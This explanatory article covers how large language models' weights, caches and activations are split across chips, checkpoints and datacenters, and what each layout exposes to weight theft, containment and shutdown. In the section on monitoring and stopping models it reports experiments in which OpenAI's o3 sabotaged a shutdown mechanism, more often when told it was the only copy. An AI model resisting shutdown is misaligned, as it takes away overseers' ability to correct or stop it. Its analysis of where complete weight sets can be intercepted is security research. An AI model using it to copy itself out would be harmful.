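# What counts as the model when weights and computation are split across machines and datacenters

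## The weights, the running copy and the service

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for calculating with them. A developer sets the weights by training the model on huge amounts of text, and anyone who has both the weights and the recipe can run the model. Developers of the largest models split the weights across many chips, sometimes train a model in several buildings at once, and copy the weights to other companies' datacenters. These models don't fit the common description of a model as one object in one place. What counts as "the model" depends a good deal on whether someone wants to steal it, use it or switch it off.

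Security research also relies on the simple picture of a model's weights as a single object. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, contrasts a laboratory's technical know-how with its models' weights. Know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, so it can't be isolated as a single digital artifact. The study implies that weights can be. This is reasonable for a file on a disk, but less clearly true once the same weights are running on dozens of chips.

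### One request

Inference is the engineering term for using a trained model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) traces what happens in the system when a user types "Michael Jordan plays" and waits for the next word.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "Jordan" includes information from "Michael". A second step works on each position separately and adds associations learned in training and stored in the weights, in this case that Michael Jordan plays basketball. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, probably "basketball", adds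 it to the text and runs the layers again to get the next token.

None of this changes the weights or the architecture (the recipe in the opening paragraph), which consists of the number of layers, their width and the order of the operations. Each request does create many temporary numbers. Most are activations, the intermediate results between input and output, which the chips discard almost at once. For every token, the attention step also computes a "key", which works as an index entry, and a "value", which holds the information itself. Later tokens need both, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them each time.

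The cache can grow large. Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers with 8 sets of keys and values in each. Every key and value is 128 numbers long, which makes 163,840 numbers per token, or about 330 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 2.6 gigabytes. Someone who stole the cache might learn a lot about the conversation but could not run the model from it.

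### One training step

A training step begins like a request, with the chips running a batch of text through the layers, but the correct next token is already known and can be compared with the model's prediction. The software then works backwards through the layers from the error to compute a gradient for every weight, a number giving the direction and strength of the change that weight needs. A program called the optimizer then adjusts all the weights slightly. A training run repeats this process many thousands of times.

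Training needs far more memory than inference. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and developers usually also keep a master copy of the weights at higher precision. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, counts 12 bytes per weight for these three items alone. For a model with 8 billion weights, *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) gives 16.4 gigabytes for the weights and about 131 gigabytes for all the memory used in training, eight times as much. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) estimated that training needs 20 bytes per weight, and that just holding a trillion-weight model in training would take more than 512 of that period's chips.

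Training also takes memory for activations, because the backward pass needs them again. *Know What You Need* (2026) reports an experiment on four chips in which each chip used 76.5 gibibytes of memory, although the model's weights, at two bytes each, would fill less than two gibibytes. Recomputing the activations instead of storing them reduced memory use to 31.0 gibibytes per chip.

Long training runs crash, so developers save the model's state to storage at intervals, as checkpoints. A checkpoint meant for resuming the run includes the optimizer's averages, while one meant for release holds little besides the weights. This difference hardly matters to a thief. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), someone who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power for inference to use the model without restriction. The architecture is small enough for an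 engineer to memorize and take away, and an attacker might also infer it from the structure of the weights. A run can leave many usable checkpoints, and each is a potential target.

### One terabyte

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each fills one terabyte. The file sizes of openly released models collected in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) show that this is a realistic size for late 2026. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights in about 756 gigabytes, almost exactly a byte each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in about 1,560 gigabytes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion in about 893 gigabytes. Both average less than a byte per weight because they store many of their weights in four bits. Smaller models often use two bytes per weight, such as a model in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*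 (2026) that has 9 billion weights and takes 18 gibibytes.

The one-terabyte model does not fit in the memory of one ordinary AI chip, so it has to run on several. Spread evenly over 32 chips, it takes up about 31 gigabytes on each. The chips also need room for the key-value cache, the activations and other working memory, so operators cannot fill them entirely with weights. By the ratios above, the same model would come with 12 to 20 terabytes of data in training.

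RAND lists the size of frontier weights, which it expected to keep growing, as something that makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Sending the one-terabyte model out of the building takes about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. But a terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive, so size does very little to stop someone from carrying the weights out.

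### Four things called "the model"

Philosophers distinguish a type, such as a novel, from its instances, such as the printed copies. Two readers who each own a copy of the same novel have one book in the first sense and two in the second. Burning one copy doesn't destroy the novel as long as another exists, and the only way to lock up the novel is to lock up every copy. The same distinction clears up much of the confusion about models, though it has more layers for software than for books.

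At the most abstract level, the model is a pattern of numbers. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose a similar definition in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, after searching 896 academic records and more than 80 policy and standards documents for a clear one. They define a model as trained parameters (another word for weights) plus the architecture needed to use them. They test candidate components one by one and find that weights count as part of the model, while prompts and activations do not. Activations are the results of a calculation and vanish after it.

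A model's weights can exist in more than one version. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the download page for a model from the French developer Mistral AI, mentions an eight-bit format and a coarser four-bit one. According to the page, the eight-bit version can be more precise in some situations. Strictly, the two versions are different patterns of numbers, but most people would still call them one model. For anyone worried about theft, that is the right way to count, because a thief could use either version.

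A complete set is an instance of the pattern. It contains all the weights, stored somewhere in pieces that fit together. Two complete sets of the same weights are replicas. To answer questions, a set must be loaded into the memory of a group of chips that compute together, and the loaded set is called a running copy. Mistral's eight-bit version runs on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each of which holds part of the weights. If the operator loads the one-terabyte model and then deletes every file on disk, no stored set remains, but the running copy keeps answering until the power fails or somebody restarts the server. An order to delete the weights would therefore leave the model running if it were carried out only on the disks.

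The service is the name, address or app that users reach. It does not correspond to any particular running copy. Beckmann and Butlin describe how a provider may route one message of a conversation to a copy in New York, the next to one in Texas and the third to one in California, while a single chip handles several strangers' conversations at once. One of these copies can fail without the service failing.

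The service can also keep its name while the weights behind it change. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses this episode as evidence of unintended goals, but it is also a case of mistaken identity, because users who chose the same name in the same app got different weights. The paper likens gradual changes of this kind to the Ship of Theseus, whose sailors replace its planks one by one until none of the old ones is left. Conversely, old weights can stay in use after a company deprecates the model on its own service. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) page marks the model as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and points customers to its successor, Large 4, but people who downloaded the weights can run the old model indefinitely.

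The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to one conversation's memory, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays his comparison with an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though machines around the world take turns holding it. This is a plausible account of what a user is talking to, but it is less useful to a security team, which has to know where the machines are.

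### Three aims of protection

Those who want to protect a model, or protect others from it, have at least three different things in mind.

When the aim is to prevent theft, the thing to protect is the pattern of numbers that makes up the weights. Any complete copy reveals that pattern, so its security depends on the least secure copy. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate route of attack, and counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. Running copies need protection as well as stored files, because they also contain all the weights. Whether a single chip's share of the weights is worth stealing depends on how the operator has divided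 the model.

RAND grades protection against theft on a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should hold off.

| Level | Attacks a system at this level can likely thwart | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional, opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
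| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they put first |

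RAND's wording is weaker for SL5, the top level, where it asks only that someone could "plausibly" claim such protection. RAND judged that level out of reach in 2024, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a first standard for it. The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation.

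A second aim is to contain what the model does, and the secrecy of the weights matters little for that. Weights stored on a disk do no harm, but a running copy with access to a company's email, code and payment systems can, even if no outsider ever sees the weights. Sun and colleagues locate the capacity to act in the system around the model, meaning the interfaces and connected components that turn its output into actions. The boundary for containment therefore has to include the running copy's tools and permissions. The link between the two aims runs one way, from secrecy to containment, because a thief can run stolen weights without any of the original operator's restrictions.

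The remaining aim is to be able to monitor the model and stop it. Closing the service cuts off customers but may leave copies running for internal work. Shutting down the running copies leaves stored sets of weights, from which anyone with access can start new ones. Neither step affects a replica in another company's datacenter. Arbel and colleagues add that the model's own behaviour may depend on where the boundary lies. A model might have reason to resist the end of a single conversation if each conversation has its own goals, but not if all running copies pursue common goals. They cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added to the prompt that the machine held the only copy of the model, the models that had already avoided shutdown did so more often.

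## How one model is divided among chips in a datacenter

A single chip rarely holds a whole large model. The operator can split each matrix across chips, assign different layers or different "experts" to different chips, or store slices of the weights that the chips pass to one another when needed. Large systems combine two or three of these methods. Engineers usually fit the combination to the hardware, because the chips inside one server, often eight, exchange data much faster with each other than with chips in other servers.

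### Cutting up each matrix

Most of a layer's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices, and most of its computation is multiplying each token's vector by them. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every large matrix. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues worked out how to choose the slices so that the chips communicate as little as possible.

Take the step of a layer that treats each token separately. It multiplies the input x by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B. Shoeybi and colleagues cut A into columns and B into rows. With two chips, the calculation becomes

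f(xA)B = f(xA₁)B₁ + f(xA₂)B₂

where the first chip holds A₁ and B₁ and the second holds A₂ and B₂. As a small example, let x be (2, 1). The rows of A are (1, 4) and (3, −5), the rows of B are (2, 0) and (1, 4), and f replaces negative numbers with zero.

| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores of A | column (1, 3) | column (4, −5) |
| Computes f(xA) | 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 | 2×4 − 1×5 = 3 |
| Stores of B | row (2, 0) | row (1, 4) |
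| Multiplies by B | 5 × (2, 0) = (10, 0) | 3 × (1, 4) = (3, 12) |
| Has after the exchange | (13, 12) | (13, 12) |

In the last row, the chips have swapped their partial results and added them up, an operation called an all-reduce. The sum is exactly what one chip with both whole matrices would compute. Cutting A into rows would work less well because the chips would need an extra exchange before applying f. They would get (2, 8) and (3, −5), which add up to the correct (5, 3), but applying f to each before adding gives (5, 8).

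The attention step divides more easily because it consists of several "heads" that run side by side. Each chip takes some of the heads and computes and stores keys and values only for those. Llama 3 70B has eight sets of keys and values per layer, so in a group of eight chips, each would keep one set per layer, or about 41 of the 330 kilobytes per token. Every chip keeps a copy of a few small sets of weights, such as those that rescale the vectors between steps, because they are not worth splitting. Each forward pass through the model takes two all-reduces per layer. Answering a request takes one forward pass for every new token, and a training step adds two more all-reduces per layer in the backward pass.

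An attacker who can read the memory of one chip in such a group while it runs gets an eighth of every large matrix, which is not enough to run the model. But the attacker can also read complete activations. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) point out in *ZeRO* that each chip needs the entire input to compute its part of the output. The complete activation vector for every token therefore passes through every chip in the group at every layer.

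### Giving each chip different layers

Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole and divides the layers, in order, into stages that run on different chips. In a model with 80 layers and eight stages, the first stage would hold layers 1 to 10, the second layers 11 to 20, and so on. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system of this kind, built at Google, that passes only activations from one stage to the next.

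These messages are small compared with the weights. *GeoTrain* (Hoang, He and Goudarzi, 2026) calculates a message's size as the number of tokens times the width of the vectors times the bytes per number. For a text of 8,192 tokens, with vectors 8,192 numbers wide at two bytes per number, the message is about 134 megabytes. In training, gradients of the same size travel back.

The drawback of running a model in stages is that each stage must wait for the one before it to finish. Huang and colleagues reduced this wait by cutting each batch into smaller pieces, so that the second stage can start on the first piece while the first stage works on the next. With K stages and M pieces, each stage is idle for about (K − 1)/(M + K − 1) of the time, or 18 percent with eight stages and 32 pieces. They found the loss negligible in practice when M was at least four times K, partly because a stage could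 recompute activations while it waited.

Developers still disagree about whether to use pipeline stages. The training software in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has no pipeline option, because tests on an earlier model, K2-V2, showed that the idle time outweighed the memory savings. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with 16 stages. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the successor model used eight, because the newer chips had more memory.

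An attacker who reads one chip in a pipeline gets complete, consecutive layers of the model rather than a part of every layer. The first stage holds the table that turns tokens into vectors, so it receives the text itself. The last stage computes the probabilities for the next token. Each new token goes back to the first stage, which therefore handles both the user's words and the model's answer.

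The layers in a pipeline stage need not be consecutive. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's training software, gives a layout for the 61-layer model DeepSeek-V3 in which each of 16 stages holds two separate groups of layers. The first stage holds the token table, layers 1 to 3, and layers 34 and 35. This arrangement reduces the time chips spend waiting.

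### Giving each chip different experts

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. In most of their layers, the step that processes each token separately has many versions, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token.

Expert parallelism places whole experts on different chips. Every chip in the group also keeps a copy of the router, which scores the experts for each token. The system sends the token's vector to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Those chips compute their results and send them back to the original chip, which adds them up, weighted by the router's scores.

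This method divides only the experts. Each chip keeps a whole copy of the attention matrices, the token table and any expert that serves all tokens, unless the operator splits them in another way. The size of this undivided part can be estimated from a training run at the Allen Institute for AI, described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026). The largest standard configuration had 1.2 trillion weights, with 128 experts per layer and four chosen per token, and used 58.4 billion weights for each token. If those 58.4 billion consist of everything outside the 128 experts plus 4/128 of the experts' weights, the undivided part has about 21.5 billion weights, less than 2 percent of the model.

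In that run, each chip held 16 of the 128 experts in each of its layers, along with all the other weights in those layers. An attacker with access to one chip would therefore get the full attention matrices for an eighth of the model's layers, but only an eighth of the experts in those layers. The chip would also receive only some of the other chips' tokens, about 42 percent at each of those layers if the router chose experts at random, as it did in the speed tests.

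Expert parallelism has partly replaced tensor parallelism in training. Experts are already small, and splitting each one across chips leaves matrix products too small to keep each chip busy. Neither Tao and colleagues nor the A.X models used tensor parallelism. *K2-Horizon* used eight-way expert parallelism and eight-way tensor parallelism inside each server.

### Storing slices and gathering whole layers

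Data parallelism divides the training text instead of the model. In its plain form, each group of chips has a full replica, processes different examples and combines its gradients with those of the other groups. All groups then store the same weights and optimizer averages, which wastes a lot of memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues removed the duplication by giving each chip only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer data. For a model with 7.5 billion weights, this reduced the memory needed for them from 120 gigabytes per chip to 1.9 when split across 64 chips. The version in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is called fully sharded data parallelism.

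*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiencies in training, describe the same cycle:

1. Before a layer runs, each chip collects the other chips' slices and assembles the complete layer.
2. The chip runs its own text through the layer.
3. It frees the slices that belong to other chips, and the cycle starts again with the next layer.
4. On the way back through the model, each chip gathers every layer a second time to compute the gradients.
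5. The chips add up their gradients, and each one receives the total for its own slice and updates it.

The gathering is necessary because each chip works on different text, so it needs the whole layer to do the whole calculation for that text. In tensor parallelism, by contrast, all chips in a group work on the same token and each computes part of the answer. According to Rajbhandari and colleagues, gathering brings total communication to one and a half times that of plain data parallelism.

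If the operator uses no other method, a chip in a group of 64 therefore stores only 1/64 of the weights, but every weight in the model passes through its memory twice during each training step. An attacker who copied the memory once would get the chip's own slice and perhaps a layer or two. An attacker who could monitor the memory or the chip's network connection for a single step could collect the entire model. Encrypting the links between chips is more important with this method because they carry the weights themselves, whereas with the other methods they mostly carry activations and gradients.

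The gathered layers can also stay in memory longer than the simple description suggests. *TorchTitan* (2024) leaves the final block of layers assembled after the forward pass because the backward pass needs it immediately. *Chopper* explains that in the first version of PyTorch's software, a new layer could arrive before an old layer's memory became available for reuse. Freeing memory only marks it as reusable, so the old numbers remain until something overwrites them.

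Combining methods limits the weights a chip gathers. *K2-Horizon* splits matrices eight ways inside each server and shards the result across all remaining chips, so a chip assembles only its own eighth of a split matrix. Tao and colleagues stopped using full sharding for mixture-of-experts models because a chip would have to gather all the experts again for each small piece of a batch, although each token uses only a few of them. Each of their chips keeps a fixed part of the model in place and, as a side effect, never receives weights from outside that part. Other developers have taken the opposite approach. Meta even gathers layers over the links between buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026).

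### Sixty-four chips

Suppose the operator divides the one-terabyte model's layers into eight stages, gives each stage to one server, and splits every matrix eight ways among that server's chips. Each of the 64 chips then holds 1,000/64, or about 15.6, gigabytes of weights.

An attacker who gets all the weights on one server has 125 gigabytes, which contain one eighth of the layers in full. The weights from one chip in the same position in each of the eight servers also total 125 gigabytes, but they contain one eighth of every layer. Neither set is enough to run the model, which takes the weights from a chip in each of the 64 positions.

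If the operator serves more users with eight such groups, 512 chips in all, there are eight running copies of the model and eight complete sets of weights in chip memory. The sets are identical, so a shard from one group can be combined with shards from any other. The attacker still needs 64 different shards but can look for each one in any of the eight groups.

In training, the same 512 chips could hold just one complete set of weights between steps, instead of one per group. If the operator fully shards each chip's 15.6 gigabytes across the eight groups, each chip stores just under 2 gigabytes and gathers the rest of its share layer by layer.

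Real systems often have more copies of some weights than of others, and the number of complete sets is then the number of copies of the rarest piece. Tao and colleagues trained their 1.2-trillion-weight model on 512 chips with eight stages and eight groups of experts. There were 64 copies of each attention matrix and eight of each expert, so the chips held eight complete sets of the low-precision weights used for calculation. They also held one set of high-precision weights, divided among all the chips, which the optimizer updated.

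*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes software that can split attention and experts differently. In one layout for 256 chips, there are 16 copies of every attention matrix but only one of each expert. Someone who counted models by the copies of each attention matrix would find 16, although the cluster holds one.

### Where activations can be read

How the model is divided among chips also determines where someone can observe its internal calculations. This matters equally to an eavesdropper and to a developer who wants to run an activation monitor, a program that checks those calculations for signs of trouble.

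| Internal value | Where it is during a request |
|---|---|
| The text, as token numbers | Chips of the first stage |
| A token's full vector between two layers | Every chip of the tensor-parallel group that runs those layers, but no other stage |
| Keys, values and results of one attention head | One chip of that group |
| The numbers between matrices A and B | Divided among the group's chips |
| The router's scores for a token | The chip or chips that ran the token's attention step |
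| The inner results of one expert | The chip or chips that hold that expert |
| Probabilities for the next token | Chips of the last stage, each with part of the vocabulary if they split the output matrix |

A monitor that reads the full vector after layer 40 needs access to only one chip in the stage that contains layer 40. A monitor for a particular attention head has to run on the chip with that head or receive the numbers from it. For long texts, context parallelism divides the positions in the text among chips, so each chip has full vectors only for its own stretch and exchanges data with the others during the attention step.

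Chips also keep most activations only briefly. Even in training, developers often save only the input of each layer and recompute the rest, which made training about a fifth slower in a test by Tao and colleagues. Rajbhandari and colleagues also split the saved inputs among the chips of a tensor-parallel group, which reassemble them just before use. Anyone who wants to record activations has to copy them before they are discarded or recompute them.

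### Where the pieces meet

No chip in the 64-chip example holds more than 1.6 percent of the weights. The weights have to be loaded from somewhere and, in training, saved somewhere, so storage is the first place to look for a complete set.

Developers need checkpoints because hardware fails often. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, reports daily and sometimes hourly failures in large AI datacenters, and says that the failure of one server can halt a training run of several weeks. It describes a storage zone, separate from the computing zone, that combines local disks, file systems and object storage. Object storage keeps data as labelled units that a program can write or fetch by name, and the draft calls it the backbone of such a datacenter. The draft also lists model theft among the major threats and mentions that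 the storage zone may share models with outside parties.

Tao and colleagues explain how a divided model is saved to storage. Each chip's server copies the chip's pieces into its own ordinary memory, known as host memory, and then writes them to files. It labels each piece with the matrix it belongs to and its position in that matrix. If several chips hold the same piece, only one copy is written. No machine needs to assemble the whole model during this process.

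To load a checkpoint, each chip in the new run determines which parts of which matrices it needs, and its server reads the saved pieces that overlap with them. The new run can therefore divide the model differently from the old one. Tao and colleagues describe this mechanism but do not report measuring a restart under a new layout. NVIDIA's software also allows the layout to change. For example, a checkpoint from a run with two-way tensor and four-way expert parallelism can start a run with four-way tensor and eight-way expert parallelism.

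Engineers want this flexibility so that they can resume on whatever chips are available. It also means that the checkpoint files contain both the complete set of weights and the instructions for fitting them together. An attacker who can read the files therefore doesn't need the 64 chips or any knowledge of how the operator had arranged them.

The size of a checkpoint is a poor guide to how much data a thief would have to copy. One checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion weights took up 1,863 gibibytes, including optimizer averages. Stored at one byte each, the weights alone would take up about 167 gigabytes, less than a tenth of that.

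The programs that load weights are another weak point. In the 64-chip example, each of the eight servers needs only 125 gigabytes of the one-terabyte checkpoint. But if the storage system grants access to the checkpoint as a whole, an attacker who takes over one server can read all of it. Separate permissions for each piece would prevent this, but would require new permissions whenever the layout changes.

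Some jobs deliberately bring the pieces of a model together. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that with older checkpoint formats, developers had to run a separate conversion before they could change how the model was divided among chips. Preparing a model for use can also require a conversion. The weights of A.X K2 were released in a different eight-bit format from the one used in training, so a program had to read and rewrite them. The account that runs such a job needs access to all the weights, even if the job is spread across several machines.

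When a smaller model is divided among chips, all its parts can still be in one server. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports on a model with 284 billion weights, stored in 48 files, that ran with eight-way tensor parallelism on a single host. Most of the weights take up a byte or less, so the model needs under 300 gigabytes, and the host had a tebibyte of ordinary memory. Each processor worked with an eighth of the matrices, but an administrator of the machine could have copied all of them.

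## Training one model across several datacenters

### Power, land and chips

Developers spread a training run over several sites mainly because one site can't get enough electricity. According to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, training clusters could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can produce. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily take one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would need work. Requests for grid connections of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities also worry that a single huge customer might go bankrupt, so they prefer smaller contracts in several regions.

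Customers who rent chips may be unable to get enough of them in one region. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a request for eight NVIDIA A100 chips in one Google Cloud region often produced one chip or none. Electricity prices also differ, from about $0.35 per kilowatt-hour for British industry to $0.12 in the United States and $0.08 in China. Zhang and colleagues designed a scheduler that places pipeline stages where chips are available and electricity is cheap, so which country holds which layers of the model depends partly on electricity prices. In simulations, the scheduler cut electricity costs by 12.6 to 30.6 percent compared with other schedulers.

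Tensor and expert parallelism exchange data within every layer, which is too often for a long link between datacenters. Developers therefore connect the sites with data parallelism or pipeline parallelism, and this choice determines whether weights, gradients or activations travel over the link.

### Meta's runs across buildings

The most detailed public account of such training comes from Meta. Li and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta has trained at that scale across buildings since then.

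Meta divides each building into zones. Tensor, context and expert parallelism stay inside a zone, pipeline stages extend across zones, and data parallelism extends across buildings. The links between buildings can carry only a third to an eighth of the data that the chips could send. Messages between buildings also take longer. The slowest 1 percent take at least 85 microseconds, compared with at least 40 within a building. Traffic between buildings makes up 11.3 percent of all traffic.

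That share is small, but it includes the weights, because Meta shards them fully across the buildings. Meta accepts this traffic because a chip can fetch the next layer while computing the current one, so only the first layer's transfer causes a full delay.

Meta wants to train on millions of chips, in regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart. To study this, its engineers built a testbed from clusters of NVIDIA H100 chips and added spools of fiber up to 500 kilometres long to vary the distance between clusters. They also switched off 32, 40 or 44 of the 48 links between two clusters to simulate lower bandwidth. Transfer times mostly grew in proportion to distance, except for a two-gigabyte all-reduce among 16 chips, which engineers had to tune by hand beyond 100 kilometres. Meta's network loses data packets more than 20 times as often between its actual regions as within a building.

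### Three placements and where they leave the weights

Li and colleagues compare the speed of three methods for using the links between buildings. The three methods also leave the weights in different places. The table applies them to the one-terabyte model from the previous sections, trained in two buildings.

| Placement | Weights stored in each building | What crosses in each training step | Complete set in one building? |
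|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharding across buildings | 500 GB, slices of every layer | Weights and gradients | Not in storage, but every weight passes through |
| Hybrid sharding | 1 TB | Gradients | Yes |
| Pipeline outermost | 500 GB, half of the layers | Activations and their gradients | No |

Full sharding protects weights from theft no better between buildings than between chips. During a single training step, an intruder in one building could collect the other half of the weights as it arrived, and so could someone reading the unencrypted link between the buildings.

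The hybrid form keeps a complete copy of the weights in every building and shards it within the building. The buildings then exchange only gradients, which don't reveal the weights by themselves. Someone with an earlier checkpoint, the optimizer's data and every later gradient could in principle recompute the current weights, but that requires far more than intercepting one step of traffic between buildings. In a test with a dense model (one without experts) of 17 billion weights, the hybrid was slightly slower than full sharding at moderate bandwidth and 6.83 percent faster at the lowest bandwidth. Developers therefore have more reason to keep a full copy at each site when the sites are farther apart.

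With the pipeline outermost, neither building ever receives the other's layers, so neither has a complete set, however many copies of its own layers it holds. In one schedule that Meta uses, two stages take alternate groups of layers, so one building would have the first, third and fifth groups and the other would have the second, fourth and sixth. Another schedule assigns the groups in a V shape, from the first stage to the last and back again. The first building then has both the first and last layers, which gives it access to both the training text and the model's predictions.

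The separation is lost if both buildings save their checkpoints to one storage system.

### How much data each placement sends

Li and colleagues give formulas for the traffic. H is the width of the vectors, S the number of tokens in a text, and m the number of texts in each piece of a batch. F is the inner width of the step that processes tokens separately. TP, CP and EP are the numbers of chips that share the work through tensor, context and expert parallelism. For a pipeline, the traffic for each piece at each boundary between groups of layers is roughly

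2 × (H / TP) × (S / CP) × m

The 2 can be read as one trip forward for the activations and one trip back for their gradients. For data parallelism, the traffic for each layer in a training step is roughly

(4H² + 3HF) / TP

in a dense model. The first term counts the attention matrices and the second the three matrices of the separate step in Llama-style models. In a mixture of experts, with E experts of inner width Fₑ, it becomes

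(4H² + 3H × Fₑ × E / EP) / TP

Suppose H and S are both 8,192, each piece contains one text, and there is no further splitting, so TP, CP and EP are all 1. The pipeline then sends 2 × 8,192 × 8,192, or about 134 million, numbers per piece at each boundary. Suppose also that each group is one layer and the layers alternate between the buildings, so every boundary is a crossing.

| Layer | Data-parallel traffic per step | Pieces per step at which pipeline traffic is equal |
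|---|---|---|
| Dense, inner width 28,672 | 0.97 billion numbers | About 7 |
| 16 experts, each 4,096 wide | 1.88 billion numbers | 14 |
| 128 experts, each 4,096 wide | 13.15 billion numbers | 98 |

With 40 pieces per step, the pipeline sends more data than data parallelism for the first two models and much less for the third. Adding experts adds weights, and data parallelism exchanges a value for every weight. The pipeline sends one vector per token between layers, and the size of that vector doesn't depend on the number of experts. Larger groups of layers also reduce the pipeline's traffic, because there are fewer crossings between groups.

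Meta's measurements follow this pattern. At the lowest bandwidth, with 44 pieces per step, data parallelism trained the dense model with 17 billion weights 28.47 percent faster than the pipeline did. The difference disappeared at 22 pieces, and the pipeline was faster with fewer. For a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion weights and 128 experts, the pipeline was 49.4 percent faster than data parallelism.

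Earlier research on distant sites usually favoured pipelines, and Zhang and colleagues also use one, but a pipeline can stall on a slow link. In their example, each chip computes for 50 milliseconds and then needs 1,200 milliseconds to send 30 megabytes at 200 megabits per second, so it is idle for about 96 percent of the time. Meta shows that neither placement is best for every model. Since many of the largest new models are mixtures of experts, developers may choose the pipeline for speed. It is also the only one of the three methods in which no building holds a complete set of weights. However, the long-distance projects described so far mostly rely on data parallelism.

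### Hundreds and thousands of kilometres

Google trained the first Gemini models across several sites. Each group of 4,096 chips held a full copy of the model, and Google used data parallelism between the groups. According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism again for Gemini 2.5, this time between nearby buildings.

NVIDIA tested a longer distance with Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights. It used 3,072 chips, half near Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back. The sites combined their gradients in three steps:

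1. Within each site, the chips added up their gradients, and each chip kept the total for one slice of the model.
2. Each chip exchanged its slice with its counterpart at the other site, and both added the two totals together.
3. Within each site, the chips shared the finished slices.

Most of the traffic therefore stayed within a site, and the chips sent the rest in chunks while they computed, which hid much of the delay. NVIDIA reports that training ran at over 96 percent of the speed of the same number of chips in one datacenter. Its software keeps a full copy of the optimizer's data at each site, split among that site's chips, so Chicago and Ashburn each had everything needed to continue the run alone.

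Microsoft is building a permanent network for training models across datacenters. It has connected its Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin to a second one roughly 700 miles away in Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft says in *Infinite scale* that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The company added over 120,000 miles of fiber in the US in a year for a network that carries only AI traffic, and it plans to connect more sites. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at the Wisconsin site could draw 369 megawatts by mid-2026, and considers OpenAI a likely user.

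Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes data parallelism, in which each chip works on a slice of the training data, shares its results with all the others and updates the model at the same time as they do. If Microsoft arranges the weights as NVIDIA did, the Wisconsin and Atlanta datacenters each hold a complete set.

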